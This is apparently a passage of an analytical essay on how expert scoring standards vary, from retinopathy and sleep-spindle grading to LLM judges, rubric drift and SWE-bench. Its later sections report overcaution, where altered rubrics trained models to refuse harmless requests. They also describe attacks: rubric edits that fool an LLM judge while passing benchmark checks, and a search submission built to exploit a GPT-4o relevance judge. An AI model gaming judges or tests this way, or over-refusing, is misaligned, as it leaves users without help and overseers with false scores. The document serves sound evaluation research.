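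A similar result from skin pathology makes a real change in the expert standard more plausible. In *Increased diagnosis of thin superficial spreading melanomas*, nine pathologists re-read 40 slides from Massachusetts General Hospital about 20 years after the original diagnoses. The original diagnoses were 11 melanomas and 29 severely abnormal moles, but the readers diagnosed 18 melanomas on average. Random mistakes would explain part of this increase, because 29 slides could change to melanoma and only 11 could change from it. But a majority of the readers confirmed all 11 melanomas and also diagnosed melanoma in four of the other cases, which random mistakes would rarely produce.

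Suppose a hospital had trained a program on the 2007 eye readings and compared it with its own specialists in 2016. The program would have found fewer cases of plus disease than the specialists, and the hospital might have concluded that the program was missing cases. A program trained on the 2016 readings would have agreed with the specialists but seemed to raise the rate of disease compared with older records. The hospital might have blamed the software for both differences, although they would have come from a change in how doctors made the diagnosis.

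None of this shows which cut-off was better. That depends on which infants benefit from treatment, and doctors may have had good reasons to become more cautious.

A committee of 34 specialists from 17 countries produced the next edition of the classification. *International Classification of Retinopathy of Prematurity, Third Edition* (2021) lists concerns about subjectivity among the reasons for the revision, and recognises a continuous spectrum from normal vessels to plus disease. The categories remain, however, and *Changes in the nomenclature of ROP according to the International Classification* (2024) explains that doctors should still use the terms "plus" and "pre-plus".

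The idea of a spectrum fits the finding that specialists agreed on the order and disagreed on the labels. But a continuous scale has no natural boundary, so it gives a doctor no basis for choosing between the 2007 and 2016 cut-offs. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2024) describes a later proposal that divides the spectrum into nine grades, each with a reference photograph. *P Score* states that this scale is not yet meant to replace the diagnosis of plus disease in treatment decisions.

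### Experts with their own cut-offs

An earlier paper with the same main title as Moleta's, *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, examined how eight specialists disagreed. Their average weighted kappa was only 0.30. But when the researchers arranged the photographs by severity, each specialist showed a consistent bias, tending to be similarly strict from one eye to the next, as if using a personal cut-off.

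Doctors in the same region may also share a bias. In *An international comparison of retinopathy of prematurity grading performance*, British readers found plus disease in an average of 14.1 of 42 eye examinations, while readers in Australia and New Zealand found it in 8.5. The British readers would also have treated more eyes, 13.9 against 9.4. A program trained in London could therefore appear to overdiagnose plus disease in Sydney, and one trained in Sydney could appear to underdiagnose it in London.

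Experts' private cut-offs also complicate the study of sleep. Sleep spindles are bursts of brain activity, usually lasting half a second to two seconds, that researchers look for in overnight recordings. In *Automatic sleep spindle detection*, O'Reilly and Nielsen (2015) tested four detection programs against five experts on four sets of recordings. Precision, the share of what a program marked as spindle that the expert had also marked, depended more on the combination of expert and recordings than on the choice of program.

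They also re-examined an older detector that two experts had helped to test. The detector found 66% of one expert's spindles and 63% of the other's, but its precision was 30% against the first expert and 58% against the second. Judged against the first expert alone, most of its marks would count as false alarms, though many may have been spindles that a cautious expert left out.

The comparison is imperfect because the second expert scored only six of the eight recordings and gave nearly every spindle a length of exactly one second. In the main test, most of the experts scored different recordings, so O'Reilly and Nielsen could not fully separate differences between experts from differences between recordings. Although the experts varied a great deal, O'Reilly and Nielsen found that two experts who had scored the same set agreed with each other more closely than with most of the programs.

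A different cut-off affects some results more than others. If an expert marks 10% more spindles, the number per minute rises by 10%, but the average frequency of the spindles may hardly change. The number per minute is the measure sleep researchers use most often, and it was the least reliable of the five that O'Reilly and Nielsen compared.

### The same tests scored twice

After a stroke, some patients stop noticing one side of the space around them, a condition called unilateral neglect. Clinicians test for it by asking patients to cross out letters on a page, mark the middle of a line or copy simple drawings.

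In *Paper to Pixels*, Beckmann, Donohoe and colleagues (2026) had 21 raters, only seven of them experts, score the tests of ten patients twice, using the rules of both a British test and its German version. The researchers had assembled each "patient" from the answers of several real ones and deliberately included difficult cases. The raters agreed 99.5% of the time on the British test's yes-or-no diagnosis, but only 85% of the time on the German version's four classes (no, mild, strong and severe neglect). Most disagreements were by one class. For one patient, about 71% of raters diagnosed mild neglect, 19% none and 10% strong neglect.

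On the second reading, 11 of the 21 raters changed a German score enough to alter a diagnosis. This was inconsistency rather than drift, because the raters did not become consistently stricter or more lenient. A program that moved a few patients by one class in either direction would have changed the results no more than these raters changed their own.

The diagnosis depended more on the scoring rules than on the rater. Under the British rules, nearly all the raters agreed that four of the ten patients did not have neglect. Under the German rules, most raters diagnosed at least mild neglect in all ten. The German test gives copied drawings much more weight than the British test does, and its more detailed instructions for scoring them did little to make raters consistent.

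### What counts as a multicoloured sunflower

UPOV's guideline for sunflowers lists seven colours for the outer petals, plus a "multicoloured" category. In *Digital Image Analysis Using FloCIA Software for Ornamental Sunflower Ray Floret Color*, Zorić, Cvejić and colleagues (2020) asked 100 people to classify photographs of six varieties. They describe the participants as agriculture experts, though some were students. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.542.

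One expert also classified 153 photographs of other sunflowers twice, a week apart, and gave the same answer for only 64 of them, or 42%. Chance would produce about 22% agreement, given how often the expert used each colour, so kappa is about 0.25. Some changes are hard to explain as close calls between similar shades. The expert called three flowers reddish brown the first time and yellowish white the second, which suggests recording mistakes or flowers with several colours.

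In response, Zorić and colleagues propose software that assigns each pixel of the petals to the nearest UPOV colour and reports each colour's share. A person then makes the final decision.

| Variety | Most common answer from 100 people | Main colours according to the software |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of Fire | Multicoloured (98%) | Orange 30%, medium yellow 22%, reddish brown 21% |
| CMS1 30 | Medium yellow (86%) | Medium yellow 38%, orange yellow 21% |
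| Heliopa | Orange yellow (79%) | Medium yellow 41%, orange 28%, orange yellow 25% |
| Dwarf | Orange yellow (50%) | Orange yellow 39%, medium yellow 34% |
| Neoplanta | Reddish brown (88%) | Reddish brown 67%, purple 30% |
| Pacino Gold | Medium yellow (59%) | Medium yellow 58%, orange yellow 29% |

Human disagreement does not explain every difference in this table. The software ranked orange yellow third for Heliopa, although 79 of the 100 people chose it. The software also found more than one colour in every variety, while nearly everyone used "multicoloured" only for Ring of Fire.

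Requiring the second colour to cover some minimum share of the petals would not fix this. The second colour covers 22% of Ring of Fire and more in four of the other varieties, so any minimum that includes Ring of Fire also includes those four. People probably noticed the contrast between red and yellow, while the software measured only each colour's share of the pixels. The human standard was quite stable on this question.

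### An average that nobody applied

One way to deal with disagreement between scorers is to average their scores, as Park, Seo and colleagues (2023) did in *Automating Rey Complex Figure Test scoring using a deep learning-based approach*. In this test, people copy an intricate figure and later draw it from memory. A psychologist scores 18 parts of the drawing for accuracy and position, for a total of up to 36 points.

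The researchers trained a program on 20,040 drawings that 32 psychologists had scored. Five psychologists and the program then scored 150 new drawings, with the average of the five psychologists' scores as the reference standard. The program's scores differed from this standard by 0.64 points on average, and the individual psychologists' scores by 0.52 to 0.68.

This comparison favours the psychologists, because each one's score is part of the average. If a psychologist gives a drawing x points and the other four give it an average of m, the reference is (x + 4m)/5. The gap between her score and the reference is then:

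x − (x + 4m)/5 = 4/5 × (x − m)

Her gap from the reference is therefore only four-fifths of her gap from her colleagues. Dividing by four-fifths removes the advantage.

| Scorer | Average gap from all five psychologists | Average gap from the other four |
|---|---:|---:|
| Program | 0.64 | – |
| Psychologist 1 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Psychologist 2 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Psychologist 3 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Psychologist 4 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
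| Psychologist 5 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

The program had seemed to rank fourth of six, but on the fairer comparison it is about level with the second psychologist and ahead of the rest. Its gap would probably be slightly above 0.64 if measured against only four people, because the average of a smaller group is less steady.

The average is also an unusual standard because it can be a score that no psychologist gave. If three psychologists give part of a drawing two points and two give it one, the reference score is 1.6. A program that returned 1.6 would count as exactly right, while all five psychologists' scores would count as wrong.

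Averaging is mostly harmless for these drawings. The psychologists were about equally lenient, with average biases of no more than 0.21 points in either direction, so averaging mainly removed differences over individual drawings. Specialists diagnosing plus disease have different cut-offs, and averaging their judgments would create an intermediate cut-off that perhaps none of them uses. A program trained to reproduce that average would apply this cut-off to every infant, even though the specialists had never discussed it.

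The training scores also contained errors. Psychologists rechecked 188 drawings whose recorded scores differed widely from those given by an early version of the program, generally by more than five points. They found 61 scoring mistakes and 18 typing mistakes. This is a sensible way to find large errors, but it misses any mistake that the program had learned to repeat.

### Scattered errors and uniform errors

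Defenders of automation are right that expert scoring was already inconsistent. In all of these studies, some results depended on who did the scoring or when. But replacing many inconsistent experts with one program may still do harm, because the program's errors affect the results differently from the experts' errors.

Suppose 25 readers share an office's work, and their cut-offs vary around the intended one with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the score scale. A program scores every case 0.3 too high. The program is more accurate than a typical reader on any single case, but across the office, strict and lenient readers partly cancel out. Their average error is typically about 0.4/√25, or 0.08, which would change a 30% pass rate by about three percentage points. The program's error is the same every time, so it raises the pass rate by 11 points.

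When strict and lenient readings cancel out, the office's totals benefit more than the people being judged. A patient assigned to a strict reader benefits from a lenient one only if she can ask for a second opinion. If a program made the judgment, running it again would give her the same answer.

Human errors also do not cancel out when experts share them. Adding more British readers would not have brought the British count of plus disease closer to the Australian one, and averaging the judgments of all the specialists in 2016 would not have recovered the 2007 cut-off. The 25 readers in the example have an advantage only if their errors are largely independent.

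Consistent errors can also repeatedly affect the same kind of patient. Beckmann and colleagues built a program that scores neglect tests by fixed geometric rules. It misjudged one copied star because the patient's tremor had left waves and gaps in the lines. The program would probably misjudge drawings by other patients with a similar tremor at every clinic that used it. If doctors had relied on a single part of the test, the program's errors would have changed the diagnoses of seven of 101 patients, each time by finding neglect where there was none.

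The program's rules are also most exact for the items on which experts agree least. When a patient copies a diamond, the program deducts a point if at least two of the four angles are more than seven degrees off. The German manual gives this point for correct arrangement but doesn't specify how much deviation is allowed, and two experts who scored the same 33 patients often disagreed about it. The program makes the scoring consistent by applying one of many reasonable limits.

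Consistent scoring is worth a constant bias when the main purpose is comparison. A doctor who checks an infant's eyes every week wants to know whether the vessels are getting worse. A constant bias hardly affects the answer, but a change of doctor might. A uniform error is also easier to correct than the scattered mistakes of 25 people, because an institution that has kept the images can fix the program and score them again.

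Measurement errors do more harm when they affect a single irreversible decision, such as whether to treat an infant's eye before the retina detaches. If a program underestimates the severity of disease, every hospital that relies on it will miss similar infants. Beckmann and colleagues argue that more error is acceptable in neglect tests because few decisions based on them are irreversible and clinicians usually see the patients again.

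### When nobody can score by hand

Beckmann and colleagues advise users to look at the scans after their program has marked them, because a person can easily see its mistakes, such as stray printing marks counted as a patient's pen strokes. But this check works only while clinics have people who know what a correctly scored sheet looks like.

The skill of scoring neglect tests would be easy to recover. After reading the manual and at most three practice examples per task, raters with no experience agreed with each other nearly as often as the experts did. Judging the blood vessels in an infant's eye probably takes much longer to learn, so a hospital that had stopped teaching it could not quickly start again.

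Software can also influence experts' judgments while they still have the skill to judge without it. Zorić and colleagues report that their software matched an expert on 91.5% of the 153 sunflowers, but the expert had seen the software's results before answering. The agreement may reflect the software's accuracy or its influence on the expert. An institution therefore needs experts to score some cases without seeing the software's results.

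The loss would be worst where expert judgement is part of the standard. If nobody could any longer say by eye that Ring of Fire is multicoloured, the pixel shares would define the word, and no later measurement could show that they had missed something. With plus disease, doctors could still find out which untreated infants went blind. The nine photographs of the P score let a doctor grade an eye without a computer or camera. They would preserve the order of severity, on which specialists already agreed, but a doctor would still have to decide at which photograph to begin treatment.

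## What counts as a good answer when a language model is the judge?

Companies that build AI systems need to know whether the systems' answers are helpful, accurate and safe, but there are far more answers than people can read. Many companies now use a large language model to grade them, which researchers call an LLM judge. An LLM judge can apply a standard written in ordinary words, so it seems not to need the more exact definition that programs for measuring bean pods or staging biopsies need.

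But the wording determines only part of the standard the model applies in practice. The rest depends on how the model was trained, who wrote the grading instructions, and which answers the writers had already seen.

### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge receives a prompt that contains a rubric (the grading instructions), a question and at least one answer. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes two common formats. The judge either scores a single answer, typically from 1 to 10, or ranks several answers.

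*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the full prompt of UMBRELA, a judge that grades how relevant a passage is to a search query.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---:|---|
| 0 | The passage has nothing to do with the query |
| 1 | It seems related but contains no part of an answer |
| 2 | It contains at least part of an answer, but unclearly or among other material |
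| 3 | It is devoted to the query and contains at least part of an answer |

Before choosing a grade, the model must consider what the searcher probably wanted, how well the passage matches that, and how trustworthy the passage is. None of the four definitions mentions trustworthiness, and the prompt leaves the model to decide how much each consideration matters. Two models following the same rubric could therefore give different grades to a clear answer from a dubious source.

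Judges' scores have three main uses. Researchers average them over many questions to rank systems on a leaderboard. Developers use them to choose between versions of a product, and some want to run judges on live output to stop bad answers before they reach users. Microsoft has used language models alongside expert graders for most of its offline measurements of the Bing search engine since late 2022.

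The third use is training, in which the judge compares pairs of answers and the developer trains a model to produce answers more like the ones the judge chose. A faulty criterion, which on a leaderboard would produce a wrong ranking, here changes how the model behaves.

### Criteria that people discover while grading

Writing a rubric requires knowing what a good answer is. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people often work this out only while grading.

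EvalGen is a tool that helps developers create automatic checks for an AI system's outputs. GPT-4 first reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. For each criterion, the developer chooses whether ordinary code or an LLM judge should check it. GPT-4 then writes several versions of each check. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the version of each check that agrees best with those marks.

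EvalGen measures agreement with two numbers. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the checks catch, and the false failure rate is the share of good outputs that they wrongly reject. The tool combines them in a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is poor:

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

The researchers tried EvalGen on 100 AI-written product descriptions that they had graded themselves. Its four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions but also rejected 39% of the good ones, which gives an alignment score of 0.66. An earlier tool that chose its criteria without human help needed nine checks and caught only 49% of the bad descriptions, while rejecting the same share of good ones. Letting a person edit the criteria clearly helped here, but the checks were still crude. On a second task, extracting information from 84 medical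 conversations, each tool caught only a third of the bad outputs.

Nine practitioners who had built products with language models then used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. They had to check a system that picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets and described each entity in a sentence. The system was instructed not to extract hashtags as entities.

Grading changed the participants' criteria in two ways. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of mistake they had not expected, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but wanted to require this only of most entities after seeing how often the system fell short. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift a "catch-22", since people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs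 to find their criteria.

The rule about hashtags was ambiguous from the start. One participant thought that a tweet containing "#Nike" should not yield Nike as an entity, while another wanted Nike extracted without the hashtag symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which checked for the symbol in the output, so it suited only the second. A grader who notices this ambiguity learns something about what the rule should mean.

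Relaxing "all" to "most" is harder to defend, because the participants adjusted the requirement to what the system could do. If they later tested a better system that extracted only proper nouns, it would score no higher under the relaxed criterion. The label "proper noun" would stay the same, so this is also criterion drift in the broader sense.

Some participants noticed the problem and resisted it. To stay consistent with their earlier grades, one participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad. This keeps the criterion stable, but it also trains the checks on grades the person no longer believes. The nine participants gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 7 when asked whether the finished checks matched their grades.

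The study was small, all the participants were experienced developers, and few had time to repeat the process. Their criteria might have stopped changing after a few more hours. Shankar and colleagues did not test this, but they doubt it, because participants revised their criteria in response to the outputs and new outputs keep arriving.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in 20 people. Five were dietitians, five were mathematics teachers, and the other ten had used such services. Each wrote criteria for three tasks after reading only the prompt, then revised them after seeing three AI-written answers.

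The criteria drifted again, but the experts had many specific criteria before they saw an answer. One dietitian wanted any recommended breakfast cereal to contain less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre. Criteria like these come from professional knowledge, so they are less likely to change to fit a model's output. This suggests that drift is a bigger problem for a new task, such as extracting entities from tweets, than for a profession with established standards.

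After seeing the answers, all the groups of people moved towards criteria based on features of those answers. So did five language models that Szymanski and colleagues gave the same task. Only the people also wrote criteria in response to errors or gaps in the answers. A rubric that a model writes after looking at flawed answers may therefore have no criterion that covers the flaw.

The judge's scores can influence the criteria too. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a project in which experts compared a chatbot's answers with an LLM judge's ratings. Where they disagreed with the judge, they tried to clarify the wording and refine the scales. This can remove real ambiguities, but it directs the experts' attention to cases where the judge looks wrong, so they are less likely to question a criterion when the judge's score happens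 to match their own.

People's criteria can also change after the rubric is finished. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) reports an experiment in which people rated research ideas in two waves. The researchers adjusted an LLM judge to match the first wave's ratings, which greatly reduced its errors, and then used it to select new ideas. In the second wave, people rated the new ideas 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but they also gave higher ratings to an idea that had not changed. After subtracting that increase, the researchers found no improvement (−0.16 points, 95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45).

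A judge's verdicts can start to diverge from human policy when users ask different questions, even if the judge and the policy stay fixed. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift", although only the set of cases has changed. A rubric written for short factual questions, for example, may have no criterion for a request to comfort someone, so the judge has to supply one.

### Stable verdicts that miss the point

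Researchers often test an LLM judge by changing something irrelevant, such as the order of two answers, and checking whether the verdict stays the same. A good judge should pass this test, but a program that gave every answer the same grade would pass too.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges in four domains with two kinds of edit. The judges had to assess whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. If the evidence supports the sentence "The method may improve performance in this basin," putting it in more formal language should not change the verdict. Replacing "this basin" with "all basins" should, because the sentence would then cover basins that nobody studied.

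The two measures are:

- **Invariance:** the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same.
- **Sensitivity:** the share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes.

A program that always returned "acceptable" would have an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while one that changed its verdict after every edit would have the opposite scores. Both programs would be useless, but averaging the two measures would give each a score of 0.5, so Chen and colleagues always report the measures separately.

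The researchers relied on people to decide which edits were meaningful, since a model might share the judges' blind spots. Three people independently labelled 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence was the original. The researchers kept 246 meaningful edits and 96 harmless ones. They then asked each judge for a graded score and chose the cut-off themselves so that every judge had an invariance of at least 0.90.

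At those cut-offs, average invariance was 0.945 and average sensitivity was 0.319. The judges' verdicts almost always stayed the same after a harmless edit, but they also stayed the same after about two-thirds of the edits that should have changed them.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | How often it changed |
|---|---|---:|
| Changing the formatting | No | 3% |
| Using more formal language | No | 5% |
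| Reordering the clauses | No | 8% |
| Strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Yes | 45% |
| Extending the claim to a neighbouring domain | Yes | 45% |
| Removing the conditions of the observation | Yes | 38% |
| Adding a word such as "substantially" | Yes | 24% |
| Removing a hedge such as "may" | Yes | 21% |

All seven judges responded more often to claims that were too broad than to claims that were too certain. The human readers identified both kinds of overstatement about equally well, so unclear examples do not seem to explain the difference. A company that trained a scientific assistant with such a judge would often fail to penalise unjustified confidence.

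A validation set of mostly easy cases can hide this weakness. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test edits are harmless and 100 are meaningful. A judge with the average scores would respond correctly to about 882 of the 1,000, or 88%, but miss 68 of the 100 meaningful edits.

The size of the gap may not generalise to other judges, because all seven tested were small or inexpensive models. The best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a sensitivity of 0.561, against 0.093 for the worst, and stronger models might do much better. Haiku gave the same item the same grade only 41% of the time when the researchers repeated the test, so its grades were less steady than its invariance of 0.917 suggests. A judge could also catch more overstatements if its users chose a cut-off that allowed more false alarms.

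A language model judge may often agree with human preferences even if it is insensitive to the quality of an answer. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters, and tested them on public datasets used to validate judges. The predictors could not assess whether an answer was right, but on MT-Bench, a set of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, they matched 67.4% of the votes, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge that matched 67% of these votes might therefore be responding to quality or only to style.

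Attempts to remove such shortcuts can create new ones. Another dataset, RewardBench, was designed so that the better answer was generally not the longer one, to prevent a judge from succeeding by favouring length. But always choosing the shorter answer is then right for 59.7% of pairs.

Another experiment kept the answers the same and changed the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark and reversed the meaning of each criterion, so that an answer that had met it should now fail. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by the model Gemma and 32.2% for answers written by Llama. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty, although the researchers checked them by hand. Still, the result suggests that a judge's verdict can reflect a general impression of the answer and depend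 little on the criterion the judge is supposed to apply.

### Rubric edits that pass the usual check

Developers often revise a rubric to make it clearer. They then test the new version on a benchmark of human-labelled examples, and if the judge matches the human labels as well as before, they use the rubric on other kinds of questions. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this check is enough.

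The researchers changed only the rubric and compared the judge's choices between pairs of answers with human preferences. In each of four tests, they used one dataset as the benchmark and another as the target, where the developer would use the rubric without checking it. The accuracy figures below are all for the main judge, the model Qwen3-14B.

The researchers deliberately searched for harmful rubric edits. They gave a second model, DeepSeek-V3, examples of the judge's supposed mistakes and told it to improve the rubric by correcting them. The benchmark examples were real mistakes, but the target examples were cases the judge had got right, with the labels reversed, so they pushed the judge in the wrong direction on the target. The researchers kept only rubrics that did at least as well as the original on a held-out part of the benchmark, then chose the one that did the most damage on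 the target.

| Test | Target accuracy, original rubric | After tuning on the benchmark only | After the deliberate search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness, first pair of datasets | 61.9% | 60.4% | 52.4% |
| Helpfulness, second pair | 59.1% | 58.2% | 54.5% |
| Harmlessness, first pair | 82.6% | 85.0% | 54.7% |
| Harmlessness, second pair | 69.8% | 65.1% | 62.7% |

In the largest drop, the judge's accuracy at identifying the less harmful answer fell 27.9 percentage points, from 82.6% to 54.7%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. But its accuracy on the benchmark rose from 68.6% to 70.6%, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have approved the new rubric.

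This is evidence of what an attacker could do, and a careless developer would probably do much less damage. Ordinary tuning on the benchmark improved the target result in one of the four tests and lowered it by less than five points in the others. Random rewrites lowered it by two to five points. Smaller losses still matter if a team revises its rubric every month and checks it on the same benchmark, because that check would not stop the losses from adding up.

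Reading the rubric would not be a reliable safeguard either, because in blind comparisons both human reviewers and language models tended to favour the altered rubrics over the originals. In one example, the original harmlessness rubric allowed answers that took account of the context, while the edited one treated not engaging as the safest choice. Both sound reasonable, but the edited one favours refusing a harmless question. Developers may not regard such edits as changes to the measurement. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* describes prompt edits as routine and often considered "non-functional", although a small edit to a judge's prompt can change an evaluation's conclusion.

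Ding and colleagues also used the altered judge's choices to train two small models. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the larger one with a model trained on the original judge's choices. The model trained with the altered rubric won only about 40% of comparisons on helpfulness and 42% on harmlessness. The training had made it refuse harmless requests too often and answer too briefly. On harmlessness, the damage also appeared on the benchmark's own questions, where the judge had seemed fine.

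DeepSeek-V3 had also written the altered rubrics, so it was not an ideal judge of the trained models. But with separate scoring models, the affected model again won around 40% of comparisons on the target questions.

Having three judges vote recovered at most 3.7 points of lost accuracy, because the altered rubric led them to make similar errors. Checking the rubric on a second benchmark helped in three of the four tests, but it did not help with the 27.9-point drop.

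### Can a model replace people who judge search results?

The most developed dispute over LLM judges concerns search engines. For decades, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams submit systems that search the same collection of documents. Human assessors grade the results, and their grades determine how the systems rank.

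Upadhyay and colleagues tested whether UMBRELA could replace the assessors at the 2024 conference. *UMBRELA* (2024) describes the tool as an open-source reproduction of Bing's method, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The test covered 77 sets of results from 19 teams. The queries came from recent Bing searches, so GPT-4o was unlikely to have seen human grades for them. The assessors and UMBRELA used the same definitions of the four grades.

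The researchers compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical. In the main comparison tau was 0.89, so the rankings from human and automatic grades ordered only about 5% of pairs differently. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA could replace fully manual grading for this purpose. They also found that having people filter or edit the judge's grades did not noticeably improve the ranking.

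The grades themselves differed much more than the rankings. For the 27 queries that people graded entirely by hand, the average numbers of passages per query were:

| Grade | Human assessors | UMBRELA |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0, not relevant | 172 | 108 |
| 1, related | 73 | 115 |
| 2, highly relevant | 57 | 77 |
| 3, perfectly relevant | 27 | 33 |

UMBRELA put 110 passages per query in the top two grades, and the assessors put 84 there. UMBRELA graded more leniently even though the definitions of the grades were identical. The leniency hardly matters for ranking systems if it benefits them all equally, but it would matter to a company that wanted to know how often its search engine returns a useful result.

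Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reply that the high overall correlation depends on easy comparisons. Some systems were so much worse than others that any reasonable judge would put them near the bottom. Among the 20 best systems, tau was only 0.51, so UMBRELA and the human assessors disagreed on the order of about a quarter of the pairs. The system UMBRELA ranked first came fifth with the human assessors. Researchers usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones, so the top of the ranking matters most.

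This argument is good but incomplete. The best systems are close together, so two groups of human assessors might also disagree about their order, and Clarke and Dietz give no figure for that comparison. They acknowledge that people graded only 27 queries fully by hand and that the results have no error bars. The low correlation shows that UMBRELA's ranking of the best systems is not a safe substitute for this human ranking, but some of the disagreement may be noise.

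Their experiment with a system designed to exploit the judge is stronger evidence. Clarke's team collected the top results from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and submitted them in order of grade. The submission ranked fifth when UMBRELA graded it but 28th when human assessors did. The team did not need UMBRELA's own grades, because a similar model with a similar prompt produced grades that were close enough.

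They then simulated every team using the judge in this way. They reordered each system's results by UMBRELA's grades and scored the new order with the same grades. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1, but human assessors gave them between 0.68 and 0.72. Among the top five, tau fell to −0.40, which means the judge and the assessors ranked more pairs of systems in opposite order than in the same order.

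The simulation is close to a worst case because the systems had the exact grades that would later determine their scores. But reordering also improved the results according to the human assessors. A team could therefore build a judge into its system to improve its results, with no intention of cheating, and still make the judge's score meaningless.

### Systems and judges that adapt to each other

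In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz combines these results into an account of how a whole field could go wrong, which she calls a "co-adaptation spiral". The evidence is much better for its early steps than for its later ones.

| Step in the account | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A judge agrees with people on existing systems | Measured at TREC 2024 |
| Developers build judges into their systems, and people find the results better | Measured in several experiments |
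| The judge becomes unreliable for systems that contain a similar judge | Measured in simulation and with a deliberately designed submission |
| So many systems contain judges that the earlier agreement no longer applies to the field | Argued |
| Companies and researchers adopt worse systems because the judge gives them high scores | Argued |

Dietz also argues that a judge has a knowledge ceiling. It can distinguish two systems only by differences that its model recognises as important, so it can no longer rank the best systems once they all meet its criteria. This could happen even if no system contained a judge. She presents the ceiling as a claim for researchers to test, for example by checking whether judges can still separate good systems from the very best after developers have used a judge to improve both.

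She proposes to remedy this by collecting fresh human judgements on current systems in every round of evaluation. Other safeguards, such as combining several judges or varying the prompt, are weaker because a developer can build the same judges or prompts into the system. Human judgement is harder to copy, though a developer could still train a model to imitate past human grades.

A deeper disagreement concerns what "relevant" means. Clarke and Dietz hold that a search engine exists to help people, so only people can provide the final standard. On this view, relevance is a matter of human judgment, like which apple at a fruit show is most attractive, rather than a fact people can get wrong, like whether a patient has a tumour. But assessors can be wrong about whether a passage answers a factual question, and a model that finds an answer they missed has corrected them. Upadhyay and colleagues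 found cases in which the assessors drew inferences that the model did not, and cases of the reverse, although unwarranted inferences by the model were more common.

In training, developers want the model to adapt to the judge. But if the rubric stays fixed, the model eventually satisfies most of its criteria. If every answer scores 10 out of 10, the model can't learn anything more from the scores. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes methods that write new criteria or make existing ones harder as training continues. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) argues that an evaluator should change along with the model it trains.

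A changing rubric can also change what the developer rewards. In one version of the *EvoLM* (2026) experiments, the share of criteria that checked whether an answer was correct fell from 26.0% to 9.7% during training. This was partly because the rubrics grew from about five criteria to between eight and nine. But the average number of correctness criteria per rubric also fell, from about 1.3 to 0.9.

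Shifting a rubric away from correctness may be sensible if the model's answers are already mostly correct and differ in other ways. But criteria that help separate two good answers are not necessarily the ones that matter most to the user. If the model later made more factual mistakes, a rubric with few correctness criteria could be slow to penalise them. A developer who reported only that the model's "rubric score" had risen would be comparing scores from different rubrics.

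### When passing the tests counts as solving the problem

Software engineering seems to avoid these difficulties. Developers write automated tests that run the code and check the results, so no language model has to judge the code. SWE-bench Verified, until recently a standard benchmark for AI coding, works this way. It gives an AI system a reported problem from a real open-source project, and the system changes the project's code. If the changed code passes the tests, the benchmark counts the problem as solved.

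But the tests are an operational criterion too, and whoever wrote them had a particular solution in mind. Suppose a program crashes when a file is missing. The original programmer fixed it by showing the message "File not found", and the test checks for those exact words. An AI system whose fix shows "The file does not exist" has also stopped the crash, but it fails the test. Another system could pass by showing the expected message only for the file name used in the test, but the program would still crash on every other missing file.

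OpenAI found the first kind of error when it audited SWE-bench Verified. Many of the tests it examined rejected correct solutions, according to the September 2026 page on the benchmark by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Models had also seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value for these reasons. At the top of the scale, a higher score could mean that a model was better at guessing what the tests would accept, or remembered it from training.

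METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the opposite error in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review AI-written changes that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The benchmark's standard for calling a problem solved was therefore much easier to meet than the maintainers' standard for accepting a change. The AI systems might have met the maintainers' standard more often if they had been able to revise their work after a review, as human programmers normally do.

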